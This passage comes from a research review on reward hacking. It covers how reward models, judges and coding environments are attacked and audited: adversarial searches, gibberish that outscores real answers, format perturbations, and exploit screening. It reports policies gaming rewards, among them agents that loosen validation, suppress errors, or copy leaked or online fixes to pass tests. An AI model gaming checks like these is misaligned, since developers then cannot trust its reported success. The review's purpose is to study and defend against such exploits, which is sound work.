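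The researchers then averaged the rewards of four evaluators: the policy itself and three fixed models from other developers. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy eventually fell again. The policy had found formulas that most of the evaluators rewarded.

This experiment did not penalize disagreement, so it does not show what a worst-case rule would have done. But averaging logarithms is already fairly cautious, because a single evaluator that gave "Yes" a very low probability would have greatly lowered a formula's score. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the ordinary average is 0.68, while averaging the logarithms gives a probability of 0.29.

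Giving a single evaluator the correct answers to a few training problems helped more than adding three evaluators. When the evaluator was given the answers to 1% of the problems, accuracy declined only slightly in long training, and with 10% it remained stable.

Judges can also share a bias against correct answers. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an answer the judge accepted, 0 for one it rejected, and 0.5 for "I don't know". The researchers made the judges strict enough to accept only 35% of the untrained model's answers, because the model never learned to abstain with lenient judges. The strict judges rejected most correct answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. When a judge rejects a correct answer, switching to "I don't know"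 raises the proxy reward from 0 to 0.5 but lowers the true reward from 1 to 0.5.

A majority vote of five judges still rejected correct answers. The training questions included twelve former capitals that the untrained model named correctly, and the vote rejected ten or eleven of those answers. After training, the two models refused to name 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known, on questions that were not in the training set. In a comparison of four judges from different laboratories, when one judge rejected a correct answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 76–88% of cases.

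More accurate judges may not make more independent errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares judges' errors on RewardBench, a set of reply pairs in which the better reply is known. Leading models made fewer errors than open-weight judges but shared more of them. Errors by leading judges from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. Leading and open-weight judges shared fewer errors with each other than with judges in their own group, so a panel that includes both may be more informative.

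A standard formula converts an average error correlation ρ into the number of independent judges that would give an equally reliable mean:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ).

With ρ at 0.42, five judges are equivalent to about 1.9 independent ones, and an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 2.4. The formula assumes all judges have the same error variance, so it is only a rough guide for verdicts that are simply right or wrong. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a similar figure in its title.

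How the scores are combined may then matter little. Afrin and Shihab used five evaluators to score 32 answers to each of 120 GSM8K problems. Selecting answers by their mean score gave a correct answer for 10% of the problems, although 37% had at least one correct answer among the 32. Selecting by the worst-case or uncertainty-penalized score gave about 11%, a difference well within the margin of error. Using five evaluators instead of one raised the percentage of problems answered correctly by about 3 points on average. The model that wrote the answers was correct on only 3% of attempts, so the experiment could have missed moderate differences between the rules for combining scores.

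### Discounted rewards and conservative training

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, reports much stronger results for a penalty. Her method divides the estimated value of an action by

1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h),

where σ_m is the spread of five estimates of the action's value and σ_h is the spread of ratings from three annotators. With λ at 2 and both weights at 0.5, an action worth 4 with both spreads equal to 1 counts as 4/3. In a grid world whose traps paid a tempting reward, the method reduced visits to the traps by 93.6% compared with a standard algorithm.

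The design makes this result much less informative about real reward models. The experiment used simulated annotators scripted to disagree at the traps: one gave low ratings, one consistently gave moderate rewards, and one gave random rewards. A trap that all three overrated equally would have produced no disagreement. The five value estimates predict the reward an agent will collect, so they are not reward models either. Their spread mainly reflects a lack of experience, and it should shrink if an agent keeps visiting a trap that reliably gives reward. The method also assumes that the expected error of the reward is bounded by a function that increases with the two spreads, which a test of disagreement would need to establish.

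The results also have internal problems. In the main grid experiment, the average true return improved from −19.8 to −4.0 but remained negative. The reported gap between observed and true return is 3.2, but the reported averages for the two are 9.1 and −4.0, which differ by 13.1.

In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) test whether cautious early training protects a policy from reward hacking later. They first trained a language model directly on preferred and rejected replies at three values of β, a coefficient that keeps the policy closer to its starting point as it increases. They then optimized each version against the mean score of three reward models, with accuracy on GSM8K as the true reward. As β increased, their measure of hacking damage rose from 31.1 to 43.0 to 145.8, and the average disagreement between the reward models rose from 1.80 to 2.03 to 2.09.

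This is weak evidence that conservative training causes hacking. Three unrelated values would fall in increasing order one time in six. The penalty for moving away from the starting policy in the second stage also depended on β, so the runs differed in both stages. The damage measure counts only the periods when the proxy reward, relative to its starting value, exceeded the true reward relative to its own. For most of training the difference was negative, and in the least conservative run it reached about −3 million, which suggests the measure was dividing by a starting value close to zero. Sahoo and colleagues propose that conservative training makes a policy's outputs less varied and so easier to push into the reward models' blind spots, but they measured almost the same randomness in all three policies before the second stage.

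### A test before training and a penalty during it

Most of these experiments combined several reward models' scores into a training reward and measured how good the resulting policy was. A test before training would instead measure how much the models' scores differ on existing outputs and use that spread to predict where a policy will exploit the proxy.

Evidence that penalizing disagreement between reward models helps in training does not show that disagreement can be used to test a reward model for hackability. A penalized ensemble score is a new proxy, and good results with it do not show that any single reward model is safe to optimize. The penalty also applies throughout training, including to behaviour that the base policy never produces, while a test can use only the base policy's outputs, or those that a light trial such as best-of-n selects from them.

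Eisenstein and colleagues ran something close to such a test. They used one reward model to select the best of n replies, then scored that reply with the other models. The others gave it a lower score than the first model did, and the difference was larger for models with different pretraining. This requires neither reinforcement learning nor the true reward. But when they trained a policy on one of the models, the models' rankings of the policy's outputs diverged further, so a test on the base policy's outputs would have understated the eventual disagreement.

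It is less certain that reward models disagree most on the outputs with the largest errors. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 experiment by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error. Labelling new examples on which the models disagreed most worked no better than labelling random ones. Gleave and Irving suspected that their reward models were too similar because they all came from the same pretrained network.

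High disagreement between reward models shows that some of them are wrong, provided that their scores are comparable. Reward models learn from comparisons, so each can add its own constant to all the scores for a prompt without changing any ranking. Eisenstein and colleagues adjusted the training to fix this constant, and a tester can also avoid the problem by comparing rankings. If one model prefers reply A to reply B and another prefers B to A, at least one of them has misranked the pair, unless the replies are equally good. If the policy can give either reply, the model that misranked them is hackable in the strict sense, and the tester can establish this without the true reward. The tester still doesn't know which model is wrong, or whether the average of the two is. Since nearly every proxy is hackable in the strict sense, disagreement is more useful for showing a person which replies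 to check. An attacker can also search for such replies.

Low disagreement shows only that the errors specific to each model are small on the outputs tested. The models may all be right or all be wrong in the same way, and the more they have in common, the weaker their agreement is as evidence that they are right. Telling the two cases apart requires judgments from outside the ensemble. Afrin and Shihab derived a bound on the remaining error from two independent measures of quality, but with 80 pairs of answers it was too loose to be useful. They estimate that a useful bound would require about 100,000 pairs.

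## Adversarial and perturbation tests of reward models

An *adversarial test* searches for bad outputs that a reward model scores highly. A *perturbation test* alters an output in a way that should leave its quality unchanged and measures how much the score changes. Both can reach outputs that the base policy would rarely produce. Searching for high scores is easy because a reward model can score any text with little compute. The tester also needs grounds for calling a high-scoring output bad, and these grounds take the place of the true reward.

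### An attacker guided by a second reward model

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use reinforcement learning to train a language model as an attacker. Their method, Adv-RM, needs a target reward model R₁ and a second reward model R₂, with the scores of both rescaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the target scores a reply above its average for the base policy's replies to the same prompt, the attacker's reward is

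R₁ − λR₂.

Any other reply earns less. The researchers tried 8, 10 and 12 for λ, so the attacker gains far more by lowering the second model's score by a point than by raising the target's by a point. With λ at 10, a reply that scores 0.5 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 20.5, while one that scores 3 on the target and 1 on the second model earns −7.

The researchers then keep only replies whose R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the base policy's average. If the values follow a bell curve, about one in 40 of the base policy's replies would pass.

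During the search, the second reward model determines which replies count as bad. Bukharin and colleagues checked its scores in two ways. In the first, a gold reward model stood in for the true reward, and the target and the second model differed only in their random seed. An attack counted as a strict success if the target scored the reply above the base policy's average while the gold model scored it at least 1.96 standard deviations below that average. On new prompts, Adv-RM succeeded every time, while an older attack that replaces words with synonyms never succeeded. Replies from a policy trained on the target for three times the best number of steps succeeded only 1.3% of the time, mostly because they were still good replies with small quirks such as too much formatting.

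The second check used three public reward models that had done well on RewardBench. Four annotators compared 50 pairs of replies for each method without knowing which attack had produced them, and two language models judged a larger set. The table gives the share of attacks that each judge confirmed.

| Target | Human annotators | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3 405B | Typical exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
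| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% | Repeating the prompt |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% | Nonsense in the middle of a long text |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% | No punctuation |

The second row shows how much the choice of judge matters. A tester relying on Llama 3 405B alone would have concluded that most attacks on the 70-billion-parameter model failed, but people confirmed five out of six. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the same replies may fool a language model judge.

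Their experiments also give evidence on whether disagreement between reward models tracks error. On ordinary replies from the base policy, the correlation between R₁ − λR₂ and the gold score was −0.05, so disagreement barely predicted quality. On the attacker's replies, the correlation was −0.70. Extreme disagreement therefore predicted low gold scores in this setting, but producing it required a deliberate search.

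Adv-RM cannot detect an error that both reward models share, because the second model also gives the bad reply a high score and the attacker gets no reward for it. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The formatted lists that became common in the outputs of Eisenstein and colleagues' policies are a likely example, if every available reward model overrates them. The exploits that Adv-RM did find rarely worked on other target models, partly because the method discards replies that the second model also scores highly.

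### Retraining on the exploits

Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of the attacker's replies to the target reward model's training data. They paired each one with an above-average reply from the base policy and marked the base policy's reply as better. Nobody labelled these pairs by hand. They then trained a new reward model on the enlarged data and attacked it again. After two rounds of this, the attack no longer worked.

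Policies trained on the hardened reward models kept improving on their starting point for two to three times as many steps as policies trained on ordinary ones, but the best quality they reached was only slightly higher. The extra steps suggest that the exploits were related to the errors that ordinary training finds, although a rival method that adds randomly chosen replies to the training data also helped considerably. Results got worse beyond about 1,000 adversarial examples, perhaps because the attacker's replies were too similar.

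The researchers had trained the new reward models on this attacker's output, so the attack's failure shows that they repaired the flaws this attacker could find, but another attacker may still find different ones.

### Gibberish that outscores real answers

In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used no second reward model. They trained an attacking language model on the target's scores alone and scrambled its output in a fixed way before the target scored it, so that the search took place outside natural language. The main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2. The table shows its scores for 100 prompts. GPT-5 wrote the reference answers, and the other scores are based on eight outputs per prompt.

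| Text | Mean reward | Share scoring above the reference |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 reference answers | 17.48 | |
| Random text | −3.42 | 0% |
| Attack, first form of scrambling | 33.64 | 97.6% |
| Attack, second form of scrambling | 43.78 | 100% |

The winning texts mix repeated strings, scraps of code and fragments of several languages. When the task was to write a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, one such text scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. A second reward model, built on a different language model, failed in the same way, with mean rewards of 16.86 and 14.81, compared with 8.12 for the references.

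The low scores for random text show that the reward model does not simply overrate whatever is unfamiliar. Scrambling alone did not work either. Before any training, the second form of the attack had a mean reward of −18.15 and about 1% of its outputs beat the reference, so its later success came from the search. Length also mattered, at least for the first form. When the researchers cut its outputs to 1,792 tokens or fewer, the average score stayed below that of the references. At the full 2,048 tokens, it jumped from about 7 to more than 30, so a test on shorter texts would not have revealed the exploit.

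Zhang and colleagues report no human ratings of these outputs, but they hardly need any. The story about the dog is better than a string of code fragments, even though nobody knows its exact true reward. The proxy ranks the two texts the other way round, which is enough to refute it if a policy can produce both.

### Known facts as a partial oracle

A tester may know many facts about the true reward without knowing the function, such as that gibberish is worthless. These facts act as a *partial oracle*, which gives correct verdicts on some outputs or comparisons and none on the rest. Some facts determine the value of a single output, such as that the lone brace a judge accepted as the answer to a mathematics problem is wrong. Others establish that two outputs are equally good, for instance because they contain the same sentences in a different layout.

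| Known fact | Score that contradicts it | Where the fact may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish does not answer a question | Gibberish scores above a coherent answer | The user asks for random characters |
| Bullet points add no information | The same text scores higher as a list | A recipe is easier to follow as a list |
| Odd capital letters do not make a refusal harmful | A refusal drops below a harmful reply | The text becomes unreadable |

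If a proxy scores two equally good replies differently, a tester needs one more step to show that the proxy is hackable, because the strict definition requires a loss of true return and switching between equally good replies causes none. Suppose a plain reply and its bulleted version are both truly worth 5, but the proxy scores them 6 and 8. A third reply is truly worth 9 and also scores 9. A policy that writes the plain reply 90% of the time and the third reply otherwise has a true return of 5.4 and a proxy return of 6.3. Switching to a policy that always writes the bulleted reply raises the proxy return to 8 and lowers the true return to 5. A similar mixture exists whenever two equally good replies get different scores and some better reply is available, and the tester does not have to know which of the two scores is wrong.

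This kind of test can also catch errors that several reward models share. If they all overrate lists, their scores will agree, but each score will still drop when someone rewrites a list as a paragraph. However, testers can check only the features that someone has thought of, and the test is only as reliable as the assumption that those features are irrelevant.

### Searching near plausible text

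Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, rely on existing human preferences to judge which replies are good or bad. Their method, REFORM, uses two language models. One was trained on the preferred replies in a dataset and should write good replies, and the other was trained on the same data with the preferences reversed and should write bad ones. As the first model writes, the method considers its five most likely next tokens and favours those that lower the reward model's score, which yields good replies that the reward model underrates. With the second model, it favours tokens that raise the score, which yields bad replies that the reward model overrates.

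The datasets concern harmful requests, and Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 checked that the altered replies were still as harmless or as harmful as the originals. One refusal to help with a cyberattack, written with capital letters in odd places, scored −1.2, while two replies that complied scored 2.1 and 3.3. Underrating good replies also matters for hackability, because a policy can gain proxy reward by producing fewer of them.

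REFORM found underrated good replies more often than did random changes or prompts asking a language model to vary chosen attributes. It had no such advantage in finding overrated bad replies. Letting it choose among ten or more tokens turned up more overrated bad replies, but the text was less readable and so less like something a policy might write.

Pathmanathan and Huang also applied ready-made perturbations (padding, capitalized harmful words, repeated harmful phrases and misspellings) to test replies and compared how much each reduced the share of pairs that a reward model ranked correctly. Retraining on the failures REFORM found, which enlarged the dataset by about 10%, made the reward models more robust on average, though slightly less so to capitalization. Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. No human checked the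 machine-made replies used for retraining. Pathmanathan and Huang do not claim that the retrained models are robust to every kind of rewording.

### The Evaluator Stress Test

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, turn perturbations into a statistic that should separate real improvement from exploitation. For each output they make five variants with a different format, for example by turning paragraphs into bullet points or removing headers. They make five more that keep the format but paraphrase the text or extract its main points. Let Δ_format be the average drop in the judge's score under the first kind of change and Δ_content the average drop under the second. Apart from a small constant in the denominator, the statistic is

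G = Δ_format / (Δ_format + Δ_content).

The test flags an output as exploitative if G exceeds a threshold, which the researchers set at 0.6 using human labels. In the paper's example of a sound summary, the two drops are 0.08 and 0.15, so G is 0.35. In its example of exploitation, they are 0.31 and −0.12, so G is 1.63, although the paper says G lies between 0 and 1.

Automatic checks are meant to ensure that each variant keeps the meaning of the original. The two versions must have a similarity score above 0.85, and a language model trained to recognize entailment must assign a probability above 0.7 to each version following from the other. About 94% of the format variants and 92% of the content variants pass, and people agreed that the versions were equivalent in 87% of sampled cases. When format variants fail the checks, the false alarm rate rises from 6.2% to 18.3%.

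The content variants have to pass the same checks as the original, so they should be about as good. A judge that scores a paraphrase of a good answer lower than the original has made an error, but the statistic counts the drop as a sign of real quality.

#### Detection rates

Akter and colleagues report that, on 1,200 outputs with human labels, people considered 74.2% of the flagged outputs exploitative (precision), and the method flagged 78.6% of the exploitative outputs (recall). These figures match the best of the eight combinations of task and judge in the paper's main breakdown, while other tables give 71.7% and 75.2% overall. Both pairs of figures are for three detectors combined: the perturbation test, a check on reasoning, and a tracker that measures whether the judge's scores still correlate with human ones. The tracker needs human labels, which the perturbation test uses only to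 set its threshold.

The perturbation test works well on what it was built for and poorly on the rest. The researchers measured the share of each kind of exploit that it caught alone and that the tracker caught alone:

| Kind of exploit | Perturbation test | Correlation tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on format | 76.4% | 48.2% |
| Confident false statements | 14.2% | 69.8% |
| Agreeing with the user | 11.7% | 67.1% |
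| Invented citations | 18.3% | 71.4% |

A false statement stays false as a bulleted list and may go on pleasing the judge, so reformatting cannot expose it.

For reinforcement learning in games and simulations, the paper reports a precision of 78.4% and a recall of 81.7%. An earlier version, *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025), gives the same figures for a set of six detectors. One of these compares the proxy reward with the true reward, and another tracks the correlation between them. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well perturbation tests work without the true reward.

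#### The three-checkpoint lead

Akter and colleagues claim that, in training runs with ten checkpoints, their alarm comes a median of three checkpoints before people notice a decline in quality. Their supporting result comes from the correlation tracker, so the warning depends on fresh human scores. The paper also reports alarms at checkpoints 3 and 4, although its stated procedure reserves the first five checkpoints for calibration and raises no alarm during them.

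#### The theorem and its assumptions

The paper also offers a guarantee. Let J be the judge's score and H the true human preference score, on the same scale. If G exceeds 0.6, the theorem states that the expected gap satisfies

J − H ≥ 1.5 × Δ_content − δ − (a term for mistakes in the checks).

It assumes that changing the format alters the true score by at most δ, except with small probability, and that the automatic checks rarely misclassify a variant. Akter and colleagues put δ at no more than 0.15.

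The proof also appears to need the assumption that the judge does not underrate the reformatted text. Suppose an answer is truly worth 6, and the judge gives it 6 as a list and 5 as a paragraph. The format accounts for one point, but J − H is 0 because the judge scores the list correctly and underrates the paragraph. The bound can also be uninformative. For the paper's own example of exploitation, where Δ_content is −0.12, the bound is only that the gap is at least −0.33, which would hold even if the judge underrated the answer. The theorem therefore does not show that a high G proves exploitation or that a low G rules it out.

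### Before and during optimization

Researchers can attack a fixed reward model before anyone trains a policy on it, whereas the Evaluator Stress Test results on language models come from policies already in training.

| Test | What decides that an output is bad | When the evidence arises |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | A second reward model during the search, then people or language models | Before the planned training |
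| Gibberish search | Common knowledge | Before the planned training |
| REFORM | Human preferences in the dataset, then two language models | Before the planned training |
| Evaluator Stress Test | Checks that a variant keeps the original's meaning, and human labels | During training |

Bukharin and colleagues' finding that training stayed useful for longer also belongs to the second stage, because observing it required a training run. Testing beforehand can also take a lot of computation. Training their attacker took about as much computing time as training an ordinary policy, and two rounds of attack and retraining tripled the total computation.

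A tester could reformat the base policy's outputs before training to see which features the judge rewards. This would not show whether a policy will learn to produce those features, and the threshold that Akter and colleagues calibrated on partly trained policies might not suit untrained ones.

### What a failed search shows

A confirmed exploit shows that the proxy can be hacked, but a failed search supports a much narrower conclusion. If a fixed attacker draws 1,000 independent outputs and none is an exploit, a tester can say with 95% confidence that this attacker produces exploits less than 0.3% of the time. This bound doesn't apply to a different attacker, or to the same one after more training.

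In the experiments, weak and strong attacks sometimes gave opposite results on the same reward model. On one model, synonym replacement had a strict success rate of 0% and Adv-RM had 100%. On another, random text never beat the reference and optimized gibberish always did. A developer who had tried only the weaker attack would have found no vulnerability in either model.

A failed search for exploits is stronger evidence of robustness if the same attacker has succeeded against comparable reward models, because this shows that it can find some flaws. The evidence is stronger still if the attacker is at least as capable as the policy in training and has a larger budget. Even then, the result covers only exploits that the tester's judge would recognize. For example, if an Adv-RM attack finds nothing, the target may have no serious errors, or the second reward model may have the same errors.

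### Exploits that training may never reach

Many of these exploits look like nothing a language model would write, so they may not matter for training. Pathmanathan and Huang raise this objection. Training keeps a policy near its base policy, so a reward model that overrates strange text will not lead the policy to produce it if the base policy does not. Lyu and colleagues similarly found that their judges' flaws had an effect only if the policy also produced the faulty answers.

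This objection applies most strongly to the gibberish study. Zhang and colleagues applied no penalty for moving away from the base policy, and the scrambling turned the attacker's ordinary sentences into non-language from the first step. A policy in normal training would have to start writing gibberish by itself. Their result shows that the exploits exist, but not whether ordinary training would find them.

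The objection is weaker for Adv-RM but still applies. Bukharin and colleagues started the attacker from the same 8-billion-parameter model that they later trained as a policy, and it found the exploits through ordinary reinforcement learning. But its incentive was different, because the second reward model's score pushed it towards bad replies. The policy that trained for too long on the target alone, without that push, rarely ended up with replies that the gold model rated very low.

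A modest change in the strength of a KL penalty can turn a rare exploit into a policy's main behaviour. A common training objective is the reward minus β times the policy's KL divergence from the base policy. The policy that maximizes this objective multiplies the base policy's odds of an exploit, relative to ordinary replies, by e^(a/β), where a is the exploit's advantage in score. Suppose the base policy merely repeats the prompt in one reply out of a million, and the reward model wrongly scores those replies 2 points above all others. With β at 0.2, they make up about 2% of the optimal policy's output. Halving β to 0.1 raises their share to more than 99%.

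A training run may stop well short of that optimum, because 100,000 replies from the base policy have only about a one in ten chance of containing the exploit. Training can still reach the exploit in stages if partial versions of it also earn extra reward.

A tester can account for reachability by estimating how often the base policy produces an exploit or something close to it, and by repeating the search with the planned penalty applied to the attacker. Exploits found under those conditions deserve attention first. Ignoring the others would be risky, because developers reuse reward models with new policies, weaker penalties and longer runs. Pathmanathan and Huang also point to uses such as ranking content, where the text comes from outside and no base policy limits what the reward model has to score.

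## Audits of coding environments before and during training

Testers have stronger grounds for calling a high-scoring output bad in coding than in most other tasks, because many coding tasks come with a known correct program that they can run alongside a suspicious one. Developers also train language models on coding tasks at scale, and two developers have described what they checked before training and what they saw during it.

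### What a reference solution adds

In a typical task, a model receives a software project's code and a bug description, called the *issue*. It submits a *patch*, a set of changes to the code. The proxy reward is 1 if the patched code passes the task's tests and 0 otherwise. The reference solution is usually the fix the project's developers wrote.

The reference solution gives an answer even for inputs the tests don't cover. Suppose a function should sort customers by age, and the tests use lists of up to three customers. A patch that sorts only the first three entries of a list passes. Running the patch and the reference on a list of five exposes the error because their answers differ. But the answers can also differ because two customers have the same age and the issue does not specify their order, in which case both programs may be right.

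A reference solution gives only partial information about the true reward. A patch that disagrees with the reference on an input the issue describes is probably wrong, but a disagreement on some other input may be harmless. A patch that agrees with the reference on every tested input may still be wrong on untested ones.

### Attacks on 49 software bugs

Rajan published his audit in June 2026 and revised it substantially in November. He took the first 50 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bugs from open-source projects, and dropped one whose reference fix failed in his test setup. The audit of the other 49 has four steps:

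1. A language model, the attacker, reads the issue, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference fix. It proposes up to three patches that should pass the tests without solving the problem.
2. Patches in which the attacker expresses enough confidence run in a container, an isolated copy of the project and its software.
3. A program compares the text of each passing patch with the reference and discards copies.
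4. For the remaining patches, another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs and marks those that the issue states. The script runs on both the reference and the patch.

A task counts as hackable if even one result differs. Showing a difference is easier than showing that the patch is wrong, so Rajan also reports how often the difference appears on an input stated in the issue.

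With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 25 of 127 patches passed, across 14 tasks. On three of these tasks, every passing patch was the reference fix itself, which left 11 hackable tasks. Without the comparison to the reference fix, the share of tasks counted as hackable would have been 28.6% instead of 22.4%. The table adds results for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which attacked the same tasks three times with the reference excerpt and three times without it.

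| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Tasks with a difference on an input stated in the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 14 | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 31 to 33 | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Sonnet 5.5 without the reference excerpt | 22 to 28 | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The rate depends on the number of attempts as well as on the tests and the attacker. With the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 hacked 28 or 29 tasks in each of the three runs, but 35 different tasks in total. The last row is closest to training, because a policy in training does not see the reference. But training gives a policy far more attempts at each task than this attacker had.

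The last row also shows why the reference is needed to check the attacker's claims. Without the excerpt, Sonnet 5.5 produced 91 passing patches over the three runs, and 28 of these supposed exploits (31%) were the correct fix. With the excerpt, 6 of 141 were. Rajan explains that when a fix is small, the shortest patch that passes the tests is the fix. The model may also have memorized some fixes, since the benchmark is public. A tester who had no reference and counted every passing patch as an exploit would have mistaken these correct fixes for hacks.

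The rate measures only one kind of error. Rajan cites an OpenAI audit of 138 hard tasks from the same benchmark, in which at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions. Such tests can also make a proxy hackable, as can a reward model that underrates good replies.

### A model judge checked by execution

Rajan also tried to repair hackable tasks by adding tests. A useful new test passes on the reference fix and fails on the exploit, which can be checked by running it on both. In one version of the repair process, a model wrote the tests and the software first ran each one on the reference fix. Of the 105 tests that clearly passed or failed, 65 (61.9%) failed. Typical causes were a wrong import or an assertion that contradicted the function's documented behaviour.

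A second model then judged whether each test blocked its exploit. Over four versions of the process, the judge approved 92 tests. Of these verdicts, 61 could be checked by execution, and 30 were wrong. In 14 cases the new test rejected the correct fix, and in 16 it accepted both the correct fix and the exploit. Discarding tests that rejected the correct fix removed the first kind of error, but the judge was still wrong in 16 of the 42 checkable cases that remained. In the version without that filter, the judge rated 7 of 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed one.

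Judges can do better on other questions, such as confirming exploits in the earlier search of terminal tasks. Predicting whether a test will fail on a particular program is harder, and it is unnecessary here because the tester can run the test.

The first version of Rajan's paper relied on the judge and claimed that 9 of 11 tasks were repaired. His later checks also revealed a mistake in his code that had raised no error. Three of the four repair runs had used a file of newer exploit texts, so 19 of their 20 target exploits differed from the patches he had verified. With only eight hackable tasks, the experiment is too small to show which version of the process works best.

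### Wrong fixes in training data

An audit can also examine patches already rewarded for passing tests. One public dataset contains 5,016 attempts that developers used to fine-tune a coding model, each selected because its patch passed the tests. Rajan chose one attempt per task whose patch differed in wording from the reference, and obtained a usable comparison for 873. Of these, 61% behaved differently from the reference on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue describes.

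He then used a language model to review these 169. It classified 60 as wrong fixes (6.9% of the 873), 91 as harmless differences, such as ordering or formatting, and 18 as unclear. A second model classified 56 of the same 60 as wrong, plus another 32. The estimate is therefore 6.4% counting only the fixes that both models classified as wrong, and 10.5% counting those that either did.

In 15 of the harmless cases, the patch followed the issue more closely than the reference did, which shows the limits of relying on a reference. In another dataset, Rajan found two tasks whose tests covered only unrelated work that the project's developers had bundled with the fix. A patch for either task could ignore the issue and still earn full reward.

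These rates are far below 57.8%, and a low rate is plausible when a model is trying to fix the bug rather than avoid fixing it. But the samples come from different projects, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

Rajan is the paper's only author, and no person reviewed the wrong fixes in the training data. All the reviewers, attackers and script writers were Claude models, so they may miss the same problems. People read the passing patches from the first attack, but not the 179 differing patches that Sonnet 5.5 produced. The 49 bugs come from only two of the benchmark's twelve projects.

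### Errors that an attack does not find

Rajan's results on newer benchmarks show that a failed attack can leave flaws undiscovered. In Terminal-Bench-Science, an agent produces scientific results, such as fitted parameters, and a grader checks the output. A coding agent with up to an hour per task failed to hack any of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then damaged correct outputs from the reference solutions in known ways, such as adding noise or shuffling rows, and submitted them to the graders. In 5 of 40 tasks, the grader accepted a clearly wrong output. The coding agent had finished four of these five tasks without finding the weakness.

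Damaging a correct answer requires no attacker and no judgment by a model, but it works only for damage that is certain to make the answer wrong. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) uses a related approach, fuzzing, in which a tester feeds many unusual inputs to the program that assigns the reward, before any model trains on it.

Such checks are still needed after careful manual repair. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro V2 spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring tasks, but Rajan still found exploits for 23 of the 100 tasks he sampled. Each exploit failed an additional test that the reference solution passed.

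### Screening by hacking agents at Xiaomi

Xiaomi's report *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes how the company prepared environments for two large language models. For coding tasks, an agent attempted each task four times. A second agent examined the attempts, the tests and the reference patch, worked out what a correct solution required, and flagged any attempt whose reward did not match its own verdict. If a task had a reference patch, Xiaomi also ran the tests eight times to find unstable ones.

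Xiaomi's main concern was a different exploit, in which an agent can find the published fix in leftover files or online and copy it. Comparing the patch with the reference cannot reveal the copying, because the copied code is correct. The designer wants the agent to derive the fix from the issue and the code it was given, so the true reward depends on how the agent worked as well as on what it submitted.

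The developers removed traces of solutions and restricted network access. They then gave a dedicated hacking agent examples of earlier exploits and let it search for more, and it found many that nobody had seen in training. The developers fixed these and ran the agent again, repeating the process as it found further weaknesses, until it could no longer find a successful exploit in any environment.

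*MiMo-V2.6* warns that a policy may discover shortcuts that the screening missed, so Xiaomi kept auditing attempts throughout training. For many coding tasks, a grading model also compared attempts during the run and set the reward of confirmed hacks to zero. With this correction, the share of confirmed hacks stayed below 2% for both models.

That figure is less reassuring than it first appears:

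- One training step used about 25,000 attempts, so a share of 2% would mean about 500 confirmed hacks per step.
- The grading model cancelled a reward when it had evidence that the agent relied on an external or leaked answer. A wrong patch that passes weak tests may not count as a hack under this rule.
- The figure reflects the screening, the cancelled rewards and earlier training against hacking together. It can't show how much hacking the screened environments would have produced by themselves.

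Xiaomi's other audits suggest that the second point matters. Policies trained without the grading model increasingly suppressed errors and loosened validation to pass tests. The grading model reduced this behaviour, but mainly by ranking the quality of passing patches, not by counting confirmed hacks.

### Fixes during the Avalon-M1 run

*Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about what went wrong after launch. The authors' company, General Reasoning, trained a model to work in teams of up to nine agents, using 147 environments. About a third concerned software, and the rest ranged from finance to games. The developers audited the environments before training and then every one to three days during it. Each audit during training covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. They looked for suspicious commands, for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, and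 for flaws in the three best results in each environment.

During the run they merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories. Many of these repaired technical faults unrelated to hacking. The table gives the number of environments that needed at least one fix of each kind, so an environment can appear in several rows.

| Problem | Environments |
|---|---|
| Feedback or error messages revealed reference answers or hidden test names | 60 |
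| Technical failures ended sessions | 49 |
| The grader made mistakes or the task was broken | 34 |
| A constant or trivial answer earned much of the score | 16 |
| Agents used an existing program where the task was to write one | 15 |
| Agents could recover the solution from files, project history or the network | 14 |

Many kinds of problems were first discovered in the agents' attempts rather than in human code review. Zarov and colleagues conclude that running the policy exposes problems more thoroughly than any other kind of audit.

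When developers blocked one exploit, agents often found another. In one set of software tasks, the developers removed later versions of the code from the project history. A subsequent audit found that agents fetched the solution from the internet instead in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. Testing only whether the original exploit still worked would not have shown that the environment remained hackable.

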